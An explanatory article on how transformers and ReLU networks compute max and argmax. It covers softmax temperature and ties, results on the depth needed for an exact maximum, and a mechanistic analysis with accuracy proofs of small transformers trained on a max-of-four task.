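# How transformers and recurrent networks can implement argmax and winner-take-all selection

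## What selecting a maximum means inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets the numbers used in those steps, called weights. Many networks end by making a choice. For example, an image classifier picks one label out of a thousand, and a language model picks the next word. Just before the choice, the network usually computes a score for each alternative, and some part of the system has to turn these scores into a single winner.

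Selecting a maximum takes one line in an ordinary program. It is more complicated in a neural network, partly because a choice is abrupt while most network operations are gradual, and partly because the choice can happen in more than one place. One network may contrast its options with each other in its weights, while another may score each option separately and leave the selection to a fixed formula. This difference matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, because both networks can give identical answers.

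### Max, argmax and winner-take-all

In the list 3, 2, 1, the max is 3, the largest value, and the argmax is the first position, where that value appears. Reordering the list to 1, 3, 2 moves the argmax to the second position but leaves the max at 3. Adding 10 to every entry of the original list raises the max to 13 without changing the argmax. Choosing among alternatives is an argmax problem because the goal is to identify which alternative has the highest value. Networks commonly represent the argmax as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else, so the argmax of 3, 2, 1 is (1, 0, 0).

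Winner-take-all is a process that leaves the strongest alternative active and silences the rest. For example, if three units start with activities 3, 2 and 1, and each active unit reduces the activity of its rivals (lateral inhibition), the activities may settle at something like 3, 0, 0. The unit that is still active gives the argmax, and in some designs its level of activity also gives the max. The literature does not always distinguish winner-take-all from argmax. Elfadel and Wyatt, in *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity*, define winner-take-all as a function that assigns 1 to the largest component and 0 to the others, which is a one-hot argmax rather than a process.

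### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and refines these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector using three learned matrices. The attention score is the dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant. A weighting function, normally the softmax, converts the scores into weights, and the position receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero (the ReLU function) and applies a second matrix and constant vector. Both parts add their results to the vector already there. *How Much Do Circuits Tell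 Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into output logits, one number for each possible output.

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Two alternatives at different positions can therefore be compared only by attention, or by a feed-forward part after attention has brought both to the same position. In models that generate text, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts. These models therefore cannot compare all the alternatives in a prompt before the last one has appeared.

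A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. In a simple version the new state is f(W·h + U·x + b), where h is the old state, x is the current input, W, U and b are weights that stay the same at every step, and f is a fixed function such as ReLU. If the inputs 3, 2, 1 arrive one after another, only the state can still hold the 3 at the third step, when the input is 1. A winner-take-all process also needs units to act on each other repeatedly, which a recurrent network can do by running for further steps with its input held constant before the result is used.

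### Softmax, temperature and gap

The softmax turns a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of item i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

For the scores 3, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, and their sum is 30.19. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first item has the largest weight, but the other two together still get a third of the total. Multiplying the scores by 5, to get 15, 10 and 5, raises the top weight to about 0.993.

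The temperature, T, is the number we divide scores by before a softmax, so multiplying scores by 5 is the same as using a temperature of 0.2. Lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the top score.

| Temperature | Weight on 3 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| limit as T falls to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

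The term "temperature" comes from statistical mechanics. Elfadel and Wyatt treat each one-hot vector as a possible state of a physical system, and a state has lower energy when the item it marks has a higher score. At temperature T, the system spends more time in lower-energy states, and its average state is exactly the softmax of the scores divided by T. This average approaches the one-hot vector for the highest-scoring item as T falls to zero, and equal weights as T grows without limit.

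The name "softmax" is slightly misleading, because the weights approximate the argmax, not the maximum. Bridle chose it in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* for a differentiable version of picking the maximum that preserves the rank order of its inputs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that "softargmax" would be the proper term. An attention head approximates the maximum by using the weights to average its values. If the scores and the values are both 3, 2 and 1, the head outputs about 2.58 at temperature 1 and about 2.99 at temperature 0.2, while the true maximum is 3.

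How low the temperature has to be depends on the gap, the difference between the highest score and the next highest distinct score. In 3, 2, 1 the gap is 1. Suppose a list of n scores has a single leader and a gap g. Each of the other n − 1 items then has at most exp(−g/T) times the leader's weight, so the leader loses at most (n − 1)·exp(−g/T) in total. To hold that loss below a chosen error e, it is enough that

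1/T ≥ (ln(n − 1) − ln e) / g

which is the bound that *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives. For three scores, a gap of 1 and an error of 1%, the scores need a multiplier of about 5.3. (The multiplier of 5 above already does better than 1%, because the third score lies well below the second and the bound allows for the worst case.) For a thousand scores with the same gap the figure is about 11.5. For three scores with a gap of 0.01 it is about 530. A small gap is thus far more expensive than a large number of rivals, although numbers do tell in the end: with a fixed temperature and scores in a fixed range, the weight spreads over more and more items as the set grows, an effect known as dispersion.

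### Hard attention and the problem of ties

Hard attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. It is the limit of softmax attention as the temperature falls to zero. Veličković and colleagues remark that hard attention guarantees a sharp choice but that training large transformers with it tends to work poorly. One obstacle is that, unless two scores are tied, a tiny change in a score leaves the one-hot attention vector unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero, and gradient-based training gets no signal about which way to move the scores. Softmax always gives some signal, though it can be very faint.

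When positions tie for the highest score, hard attention needs a rule for assigning the weight. Yang, Chiang and colleagues distinguish three such rules in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024). For the scores 3, 3, 1, leftmost-hard attention gives (1, 0, 0), rightmost-hard attention gives (0, 1, 0), and average-hard attention gives (½, ½, 0). Lowering the temperature of a softmax leads to the average version, since equal scores get equal weights at any temperature. To imitate the leftmost version, Yang and colleagues subtract a small penalty that grows with position, so that the earliest of the tied positions scores slightly higher than the others, and then magnify the resulting scores. The penalty is too small to overturn a real difference between scores.

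Ties also make the argmax discontinuous, which is a deeper problem than needing a convention to break them. If the scores are 2.001, 2 and 1, lowering the first to 1.999 changes the max only from 2.001 to 2, because the max is a continuous function of the scores. But the argmax moves from the first position to the second, and its one-hot form changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can cause this jump.

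Yang and colleagues observe that a transformer is a composition of continuous functions. The usual recurrent updates are too, so neither kind of network can compute an exact argmax over all real-valued scores. An output that is close to 1 on one side of a tie and close to 0 on the other must pass through ½ somewhere in between, and training can only narrow the band in which this happens. When two scores differ by d, a softmax at temperature T gives the higher one a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). For the higher score to get 99% of the weight, d must be at least 4.6 at temperature 1, 0.92 at temperature 0.2, and 0.046 at temperature 0.01. At an exact tie, the weights are equal at any temperature.

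This matters less for networks that read tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so a given hard-attention transformer has a smallest gap on those inputs, and it is greater than zero. They prove that a softmax transformer with the same weights, run at a temperature not much below that gap, reproduces the hard-attention outputs to within a chosen error. The temperature may have to fall as inputs get longer. Scores that can take any real value have no smallest gap, so no single positive temperature is low enough for all of them. Continuity does not rule out computing the max exactly, but whether a network can do so remains open.

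### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out which parts of a trained network carry out a selection by interfering with its activations, the internal numbers it produces on a particular input. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what the network does without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also describes mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled because an activation of zero isn't special.

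Removing an alternative from a softmax requires setting its score to minus infinity, which is how text-generating transformers block attention to later positions. A score of zero still gives the alternative some weight, because exp(0) is 1. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, setting the first to zero leaves the first alternative with a weight of 0.09. With scores of −1, −2 and −3, setting the last to zero makes the last alternative win.

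A fall in accuracy after an ablation also doesn't by itself show that the removed component makes the choice, since a component can be essential to the task for other reasons. Removing almost anything does some harm, so Li and Subramani compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same number and type. On most of their six tasks, the components they had identified mattered more than the random ones. But removing the attention heads and feed-forward blocks identified for one task hurt that task hardly more than removing those identified for another task did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of identification and 5.4 with a second.

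Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with a chosen value or with the value from another input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one activation. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which normally leads to "Rome", and substitutes the saved activation for the model's own. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives another reason to prefer patching: zeroing an attention head's output can insert values that never occur on real inputs, whereas the head's output on another real input stays within the range that later parts of the network received in training.

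The direction of a patch also affects what it shows. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which show that an activation is sufficient for it, from patches that break a behaviour, which show that the activation is necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two components do the same job in parallel, breaking one may change nothing.

### Built-in and learned comparison

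The softmax formula itself compares scores, so training does not have to produce the comparison. The ratio of any two weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), which depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the lists 3, 2, 1 and 13, 12, 11 give identical weights. Even an untrained attention head with random parameters gives the most weight to its highest score. Training makes the scores meaningful and may spread them further apart.

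In many systems, a classifier computes output logits, and then a line of ordinary code takes the largest. The weights may produce each logit without comparing it to the others. If so, an investigator who searches the weights for a mechanism that compares the alternatives won't find one, even though the system reliably picks the best alternative.

Elsewhere in a network, no fixed formula makes this selection, so the weights have to. A learned comparison is a computation in trained weights whose result depends on the difference between the internal scores of two or more alternatives. The smallest example is a single ReLU unit with a weight of +1 on the score of A and −1 on the score of B. It outputs 1 for scores of 3 and 2, and 0 for scores of 2 and 3. ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so the comparison depends on the negative weight on B, which is learned in training. Without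 that weight, the unit would simply copy A's score when that score is positive.

Patching can expose the dependence in either case. Raising B's score lowers A's weight in a softmax, just as it lowers the ReLU unit's output. The two cases differ in where the effect begins. If patching B leaves A's score unchanged up to the softmax and changes only A's weight after it, the comparison comes from the architecture. If A's score changes before the softmax, the comparison comes from the trained weights or an earlier softmax.

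## Exact maximum in ReLU networks

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The unit ReLU(a − b) outputs the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if a is not larger, so adding b gives the larger of the two. In a plain stack of layers, b also has to pass through a ReLU, which would turn it into 0 if it were negative. Two more units solve this, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). One hidden layer of three units can therefore compute the maximum of two numbers.

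A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the exact maximum of three numbers. The output of each hidden unit bends along a flat boundary that extends across the whole input space. For example, ReLU(a − b) bends wherever a = b. The maximum of a, b and c bends at a = b only where c is smaller than both, because when c is the largest, small changes in a and b don't affect the maximum. A weighted sum of units from a single layer bends either along a whole boundary or not at all, so it cannot equal the maximum everywhere. A second hidden layer removes this restriction.

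### A tournament of pairwise comparisons

The obvious method for more numbers is a knockout tournament. With the inputs 6, 2, 3 and 5, the first hidden layer compares 6 with 2 and 3 with 5:

2 + ReLU(6 − 2) = 6

5 + ReLU(3 − 5) = 5

The second hidden layer compares the two winners:

5 + ReLU(6 − 5) = 6

Each round halves how many numbers remain, so a tournament over n numbers takes log₂(n) hidden layers, rounded up. Four numbers take two layers and a thousand take ten. The tournament uses n − 1 comparisons with three units each, so a thousand numbers take about 3,000 units.

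The three first-layer units for the match that 6 wins hold 4 (the difference), 2 and 0. No single one of them holds the 6, and the weights into the second layer add them up. Anyone who knows the pairings can still recover the winner of every match by adding and subtracting a few activations.

### How many layers the maximum needs

For several years it was not known whether a ReLU network could compute the maximum in fewer layers. The answer matters for every function that ReLU networks can compute. These are exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, and Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that each one is a sum of maxima with plus and minus signs. A network can compute these maxima in parallel, so a depth that is enough for the maximum is enough for all of these functions.

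Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament depth is necessary. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for networks whose weights are all whole numbers. But Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues refuted it for general weights by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history.

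In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues used a computer search to extend this to ten numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, and later that year they reached twelve. They fixed a family of two-layer building blocks, each of which takes the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and looked for a signed combination of blocks that equals the maximum, rather than searching over weights. The maximum does not depend on the order of the inputs, so they could sum each block over all orderings and check the result only on inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, the larger of any two entries is the later one, which turns the search into linear equations that a computer can solve exactly in fractions. For six numbers there were 144 candidate blocks, and the solution used 4. For twelve there were about 12.3 million, and the solution used 16,536.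 They did not have enough computing power for thirteen.

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different solutions for five to eight numbers. Rueß and colleagues also showed how to reuse the twelve-number network inside deeper ones, which raised the largest number of inputs that each depth was known to handle.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
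|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the exact maximum of any number of inputs. Two other proofs appeared the same month, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and the other in Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026). One hidden layer is not enough for three inputs, so two is the minimum for three or more.

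### Building the maximum from signed pieces

Brunck and colleagues represent a maximum of linear functions as a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are the coefficients of those functions. For example, max(a, b) corresponds to the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the maximum of three numbers to a triangle, and the maximum of n numbers to a simplex, the n-cornered version of a triangle.

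Each pairwise maximum corresponds to a segment, and adding segments that point in different directions gives a slanted box. A second-layer unit can take the maximum of such a sum and another linear function. Geometrically, this adds a point to the box and makes a pyramid with the box as its base. The problem is then to build a simplex by adding and subtracting these pyramids.

Cutting a polytope into pieces does not add layers. If a cut divides a polytope in two, the function for the whole equals the sum of the functions for the two parts, minus the function for the face they share. That face has a lower dimension, so its function is a combination of maxima over fewer numbers. Brunck and colleagues work upwards from small n, so they already have two-layer networks for these combinations. They can therefore ignore the shared faces and match only the full-dimensional parts.

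Their more direct proof starts by centring the simplex, enlarging it n times and cutting it up according to which coordinates are positive. Ignoring lower-dimensional pieces, this leaves n copies of the original simplex. They then cover the enlarged simplex again with overlapping pyramids, each with a plus or minus sign. At almost every point, the signed count of pyramids depends only on which piece the point is in, and within each of the n copies its absolute value is (n − 1)!. The signed pyramids therefore sum to n! simplices, up to an overall sign, and dividing by n! gives one simplex. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also translated this proof into the proof checker Lean.

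The resulting formula has n! · 2ⁿ⁻² signed pyramids, which is 11,520 for six numbers, not counting the leftovers. It also needs precise weights, because of the division by n!. Brunck and colleagues show that the number of bits per weight only has to grow polynomially with n. Some growth is unavoidable, because a theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert implies that every prime number below √n must divide some denominator in a two-layer network, which takes roughly √n bits.

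Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2. A two-layer network with such weights can approximate the maximum of ten or more numbers but cannot equal it on all real inputs, because that requires denominators with a factor of 3. Binary fractions are enough for six numbers. Cheng (2026) proved in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that a two-layer network with whole-number weights can output twice the maximum of six numbers, and halving the final weights gives the maximum. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such a network can output is either 2 or 6 times. Nobody has determined which, so it is not known whether binary fractions are enough.

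Networks with two hidden layers also have to be wide. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that to compute the maximum of n numbers, the wider of the two layers needs at least about n²/8 units, or about 125,000 for a thousand numbers. The maximum has a bend for every pair of inputs, where one overtakes the other. If the first layer is too narrow, it contains none of the bends between some three of the inputs. Setting all the other inputs far below those three makes the first layer linear, so the second would have to compute the maximum of three numbers by itself, which a single hidden layer cannot do.

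The known general constructions are far wider than that. Zimmermann reduced the growth of the second layer from 2 to the power of roughly n² to an exponent of roughly n log n, but the formula still gives a second layer of 315,872 units for six numbers. Extracting the weights is computationally intractable for large n.

### Inside a two-layer network for six numbers

A network designed for one particular n can be much smaller. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a network for six numbers, with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. A computer search found the formula behind the network, and Myrisiotis proved the formula by hand.

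If the inputs x₀ to x₅ are placed around the corners of a hexagon, the formula uses the maximum of every pair except those at opposite corners. These twelve pairs are the six edges and the six short diagonals, which skip one corner.

12 · max(x₀, …, x₅) = 2 · (sum of the six edge maxima) + (21 absolute values) − (18 absolute values)

Inside each absolute value, some pairwise maxima count positively and others negatively. One of the 21 positive terms is

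|2·max(x₅, x₀) − 2·max(x₁, x₂)|

and one of the 18 negative terms is

|max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₅, x₀) − max(x₁, x₂) − max(x₃, x₄)|

The first layer has 15 difference units and 2 units that carry x₁. Together, these units supply all twelve pairwise maxima. Each absolute value takes one unit in the second layer because |t| = 2·ReLU(t) − t, and two more units carry the linear part.

Suppose the inputs are 9, 2, 3, 5, 1 and 4. The linear part contributes 4.33 to the output. Of the 39 units for absolute values, 17 are active. The ten with positive output weights add 8.67, and the seven with negative output weights subtract 4. The output is 4.33 + 8.67 − 4 = 9, although no unit in the network has an activation of 9.

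The proof first rotates the hexagon so that the largest number is at x₀, which leaves the formula unchanged. The two edges that meet there both have the overall maximum. The other four edges fall short of it, here by 6, 4, 4 and 5. For the formula to hold, the signed absolute values must add up to twice the total shortfall, here 38. Myrisiotis goes through the possible orderings within small triangles of neighbouring corners and shows that everything else cancels. A tournament on six numbers would need a third hidden layer, but only 17 units instead of 58.

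### From the largest value to a winner signal

All these networks output the max, whereas a choice needs the argmax. For two numbers, that means a signal of 1 when a is larger and 0 when b is larger. Because the network is continuous, this signal cannot jump at a tie, but it can rise steeply, using two units and a slope k:

signal = ReLU(k(a − b) + ½) − ReLU(k(a − b) − ½)

The signal is exactly 1 when a leads by at least 1/(2k) and exactly 0 when b leads by that much. In between, it rises linearly with a − b and equals ½ at a tie. With k = 100, any lead of 0.005 or more gives exactly 0 or 1, while a lead of 0.002 for a gives 0.7. A softmax over two scores never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Increasing k narrows the band where the signal falls between 0 and 1, but it also magnifies noise. At k = 100, an error of 0.001 in a − b shifts the signal by 0.1 inside the band.

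The same idea extends to n numbers once the network has computed their maximum, M. One more hidden layer can compute a signal ReLU(1 − k(M − xᵢ)) for each input xᵢ, which is 1 for the largest input and 0 for any input smaller by at least 1/k. For 6, 2, 3 and 5 with k = 1, the signals are (1, 0, 0, 0), the one-hot argmax. If the 5 were 5.9, its signal would be 0.9. Inputs tied for the maximum all get a signal of 1, whereas a softmax would divide the weight among them.

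### Detecting the comparison

A tournament is easy to interpret because each ablation has a simple effect. With the inputs 6, 2, 3 and 5, zeroing the unit that computes ReLU(6 − 2) eliminates the 6, so the network outputs 5, the largest of the remaining numbers.

Ablating the six-number network gives more confusing results. With the inputs 9, 2, 3, 5, 1 and 4, zeroing the second-layer unit for the positive term shown above lowers the output from 9 to 7, which isn't one of the inputs. Zeroing the unit for the negative term raises it to 10, more than any input. The two largest numbers, 9 and 5, are at opposite corners of the hexagon, so no first-layer unit compares them directly. The second layer compares them only as parts of larger sums. An investigator would not find a series of intermediate winners, even though the network compares its inputs throughout and always outputs the largest.

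These depth results don't show whether training would produce such networks, because their weights were derived from geometry and exact algebra. The two-layer constructions depend on many terms cancelling exactly, while training usually rewards a small average error. A network can achieve a small error without these constructions, since one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate the maximum as closely as desired over a bounded range. However, Safran points out that the maximum is not one of the rapidly oscillating functions that seem to be hard to learn. The single difference unit is a much simpler target for training, and researchers have found such units in small trained recurrent networks.

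## A one-layer transformer trained to output the largest of four numbers

Training can also produce a network that finds a maximum. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task they call Max-of-K, with K = 4. The models have one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part, so unlike the ReLU constructions, they have no ReLU units that could subtract one number from another.

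Each number and each of the four positions has a learned vector with 32 entries. The model adds each number's vector to the vector for its position, and the attention head then gathers information at the last position. A final matrix turns the vector there into logits for the 64 possible answers, and a line of ordinary code picks the answer with the largest logit. The model has 8,320 weights.

The 151 models differ only in their random seeds. Each was trained in under an hour on an ordinary processor, using 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Gross and colleagues tested the models on every possible sequence and found a mean accuracy of 0.9992, which is too high to be explained by memorisation of the training sequences.

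The models output the value of the largest number, not its position, so ties are not a problem. Given the input 63, 63, 5, 10, the head can split its attention weight between the two 63s and still output 63.

### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head has four learned matrices: query, key, value and output. They act only in pairs, so the head is easier to understand as two circuits. The QK circuit combines the query and key matrices with the vectors for the numbers. It takes two tokens and gives the attention score from one to the other, which determines where attention goes. The OV circuit combines the value and output matrices with the number vectors and the final matrix. It takes one token and gives the amount that token would add to each of the 64 output logits if it received all the attention, which determines what the head copies.

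There is also a direct path. Since the head adds its result to the vector already at the last position, the last number can influence the logits without passing through the head. For the numbers t₁ to t₄, leaving out position effects, the model computes

logits = w₁·OV(t₁) + w₂·OV(t₂) + w₃·OV(t₃) + w₄·OV(t₄) + direct(t₄)

where the weights w₁ to w₄ are the softmax of the four scores QK(t₄, t₁) to QK(t₄, t₄). With only 64 possible numbers, anyone who has the weights can multiply out the matrices and write each circuit as a table of 64 rows and 64 columns.

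Gross and colleagues broke down the QK table with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. One pattern dominates, with a size of about 7,800 compared with about 13 for the next largest. Its column, which covers the number at the last position, is almost constant. Its row, which covers the number receiving attention, rises steadily as that number goes from 0 to 63. The attention score therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention, whatever the last number is. The score rises by 1.236 on average each time that number increases by 1, which multiplies the attention weight by exp(1.236), or about 3.44.

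The OV table is close to a copying table. In almost every row, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attention on 40 mostly raises the logit for 40. The other entries are about 21.7 lower on average. Copying can't be exact, because each number passes through a vector of 32 entries and an exact copying table for 64 numbers would need 64. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but this hardly affects accuracy, since the largest number is 6 or less in only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences. A random training set of 384,000 would include about 55 of these sequences, which may be why the models never learned to copy such small numbers.

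Position has little effect. It changes the attention scores by about 0.31 on average, and zeroing that contribution left mean accuracy practically unchanged at 0.9993. The direct path is also weak, with entries of about 2.5. It mainly raises the logits of large numbers slightly, which makes sense because the largest of four random numbers is usually large.

### How partial attention gives the right answer

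The attention head doesn't have to put all its weight on the largest number. Consider 63, 62, 10, 5. The 63 gets about 3.44 times the weight of the 62, and the other two get almost nothing, so the weight on 63 is

3.44 / (3.44 + 1) ≈ 0.775

If the sequence is 63, 62, 62, 62, the attention weight on 63 falls to 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 0.53, and the three 62s get the rest.

The three 62s all raise the logit for 62, so their attention weights add together, while the 63 raises the logit for 63. If copying raises the matching logit by 21.7 more than every other logit per unit of attention weight, the lead of 63 over 62 is 21.7 times the difference between the weight on the 63 and the total weight on the 62s.

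| Sequence | Weight on 63 | Total weight on 62 | Lead of logit 63 over logit 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63, 62, 10, 5 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 11.9 |
| 63, 62, 62, 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 5.7 |
| 63, 62, 62, 62 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

The softmax makes a partial selection. The last line of code takes the argmax over the output logits, which gives a definite answer even when the lead is only 1.5.

In this idealised version, the model is right on every sequence if one step up in size multiplies the weight by more than 3, because there can be at most three copies of the runner-up. That requires the score to rise by more than ln 3, or about 1.10, per step. The measured rise is 1.236, which leaves a margin of 0.14 in the worst case, so a position effect of average size could reverse the answer. But only 252 of the 16.8 million sequences are worst cases, with one number and three copies of the number just below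 it. In a random sequence the two largest numbers are about 13 apart on average, and with that gap the largest gets practically all the weight. The same calculation suggests that adding a fifth number could cause an error, and this problem becomes serious on longer inputs.

### Proofs of accuracy as a test of the explanation

An explanation can fit the tables and still leave out something important, so Gross and colleagues tested theirs by using it to prove that the models are accurate. Each proof combines a general argument about any model with this architecture and a computation on one model's weights. The computation gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy, and the argument proves that the bound is valid. If the explanation captures how the model works, it should allow a proof that needs much less computation than checking every input.

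The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the values that do the most damage.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences, without using any explanation of how the model works. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Four numbers was the longest input for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly run this proof.

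The cubic proof uses the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other number that fills any remaining places. To see why this is enough, suppose that on 63, 62, 40, 10 the model gives some other answer a higher logit than 63. Multiplying the difference between the two logits by the softmax denominator, which is positive, gives a positive sum with one term for each of the four numbers. Replacing the smaller of the terms for 62 and 40 with the larger keeps the sum positive, so the model must also be wrong on either 63, 62, 62, 10 or 63, 40, 40, 10. Checking that the model is right on those two sequences therefore proves that it is right on the original.

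That argument leaves out position, so the proof assumes the worst order of the numbers and bounds the other position effects separately. It is called the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of tokens. On average it guarantees an accuracy of 0.953 with about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The model gets most of the sequences in the gap between 0.953 and 0.9992 right, but the proof doesn't count them. For example, it doesn't count 63, 62, 40, 10 as correct if the model fails on 63, 62, 62, 10 in the worst order.

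Even shorter proofs have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which they do by using the fact that larger numbers get higher attention scores. If the other numbers are all well below the largest, they get little attention, so the proof can group them and assume that copying each one does as much harm as copying the worst in the group. The proof also assumes the worst case for the direct path, regardless of which number is last.

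| Proof | Approximate operations | Mean accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 0.349 |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to the correct answer and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But if a proof bounds the parts separately, the minimum is 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. The averaging trick in the table reduces this loss by moving the average effect of one part, for each value of y, into the other before the worst cases are computed. In this example, that gives the correct total of 0.

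The 0.953 bound is less informative about the mechanism than it looks. The cubic proof uses the three paths and the weakness of position effects, but not the fact that attention scores rise with the size of the number. The sub-cubic proofs do use that fact, and the best of them guarantees only about 70% accuracy. The explanation isn't precise enough to rule out failure on the other 30% of sequences without more computation, though it may still hold there.

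Variation among the 151 models supports this reading. Some proofs replace the QK table with its dominant pattern and assume the worst case for the rest. These proofs tend to guarantee higher accuracy for models in which that pattern is more dominant, even though they use the same amount of computation. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a better bound. Gross and colleagues could not take this kind of shortcut with the OV circuit. They had to multiply out its full table, partly because they don't know how the model copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

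Small errors are another obstacle. Approximating the whole QK table by one pattern introduces little error. But if we approximate each of the matrices behind it separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the resulting guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would be a serious problem for deeper networks.

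Longer inputs are less of a problem for models trained on them. For models trained on 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed a mean accuracy of 0.884 in under two minutes, whereas brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a ReLU layer in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to judge between rival explanations of the same networks. Researchers wrote these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs using a tool that automatically breaks activations into features, but the error terms are still too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

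### Why training concentrates attention

The proofs concern finished models, and don't explain why training makes attention favour one number so strongly. Part of the reason is a property of the softmax. Let the payoff of a token be the amount by which full attention on it would help the correct answer. The head's output then has a payoff f, the weighted average of the payoffs of its tokens. Raising the attention score of token i changes f at the rate

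(weight of i) × (payoff of i − f)

Training therefore raises the scores of tokens with above-average payoffs and lowers the rest. With two tokens whose payoffs are 1 and 0, the better token's score rises at a rate of 0.25 when the weights are equal and about 0.01 when it already has 99% of the weight. The rate keeps shrinking as that token gains weight, but it never reaches zero.

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, worked out where this process leads. In the main version of their model, the only trainable part is a query vector p, and the score of a token is the dot product of p with its key k. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that reduces the loss, the measure of error used in training. Under their assumptions, p grows longer without limit, which has the same effect as lowering the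 temperature towards zero. Its direction settles on that of the shortest p for which

p · (k of the selected token − k of any other token) ≥ 1

holds for all the training inputs. For a given length of p, this direction makes the smallest gap between a selected token and a rival as large as possible. It is the max-margin solution, which a classical method called the support vector machine finds when it separates two groups of points. The smallest gap determines the direction because a rival's weight shrinks exponentially with its gap, so once p is long, the closest rivals cause almost all the remaining loss.

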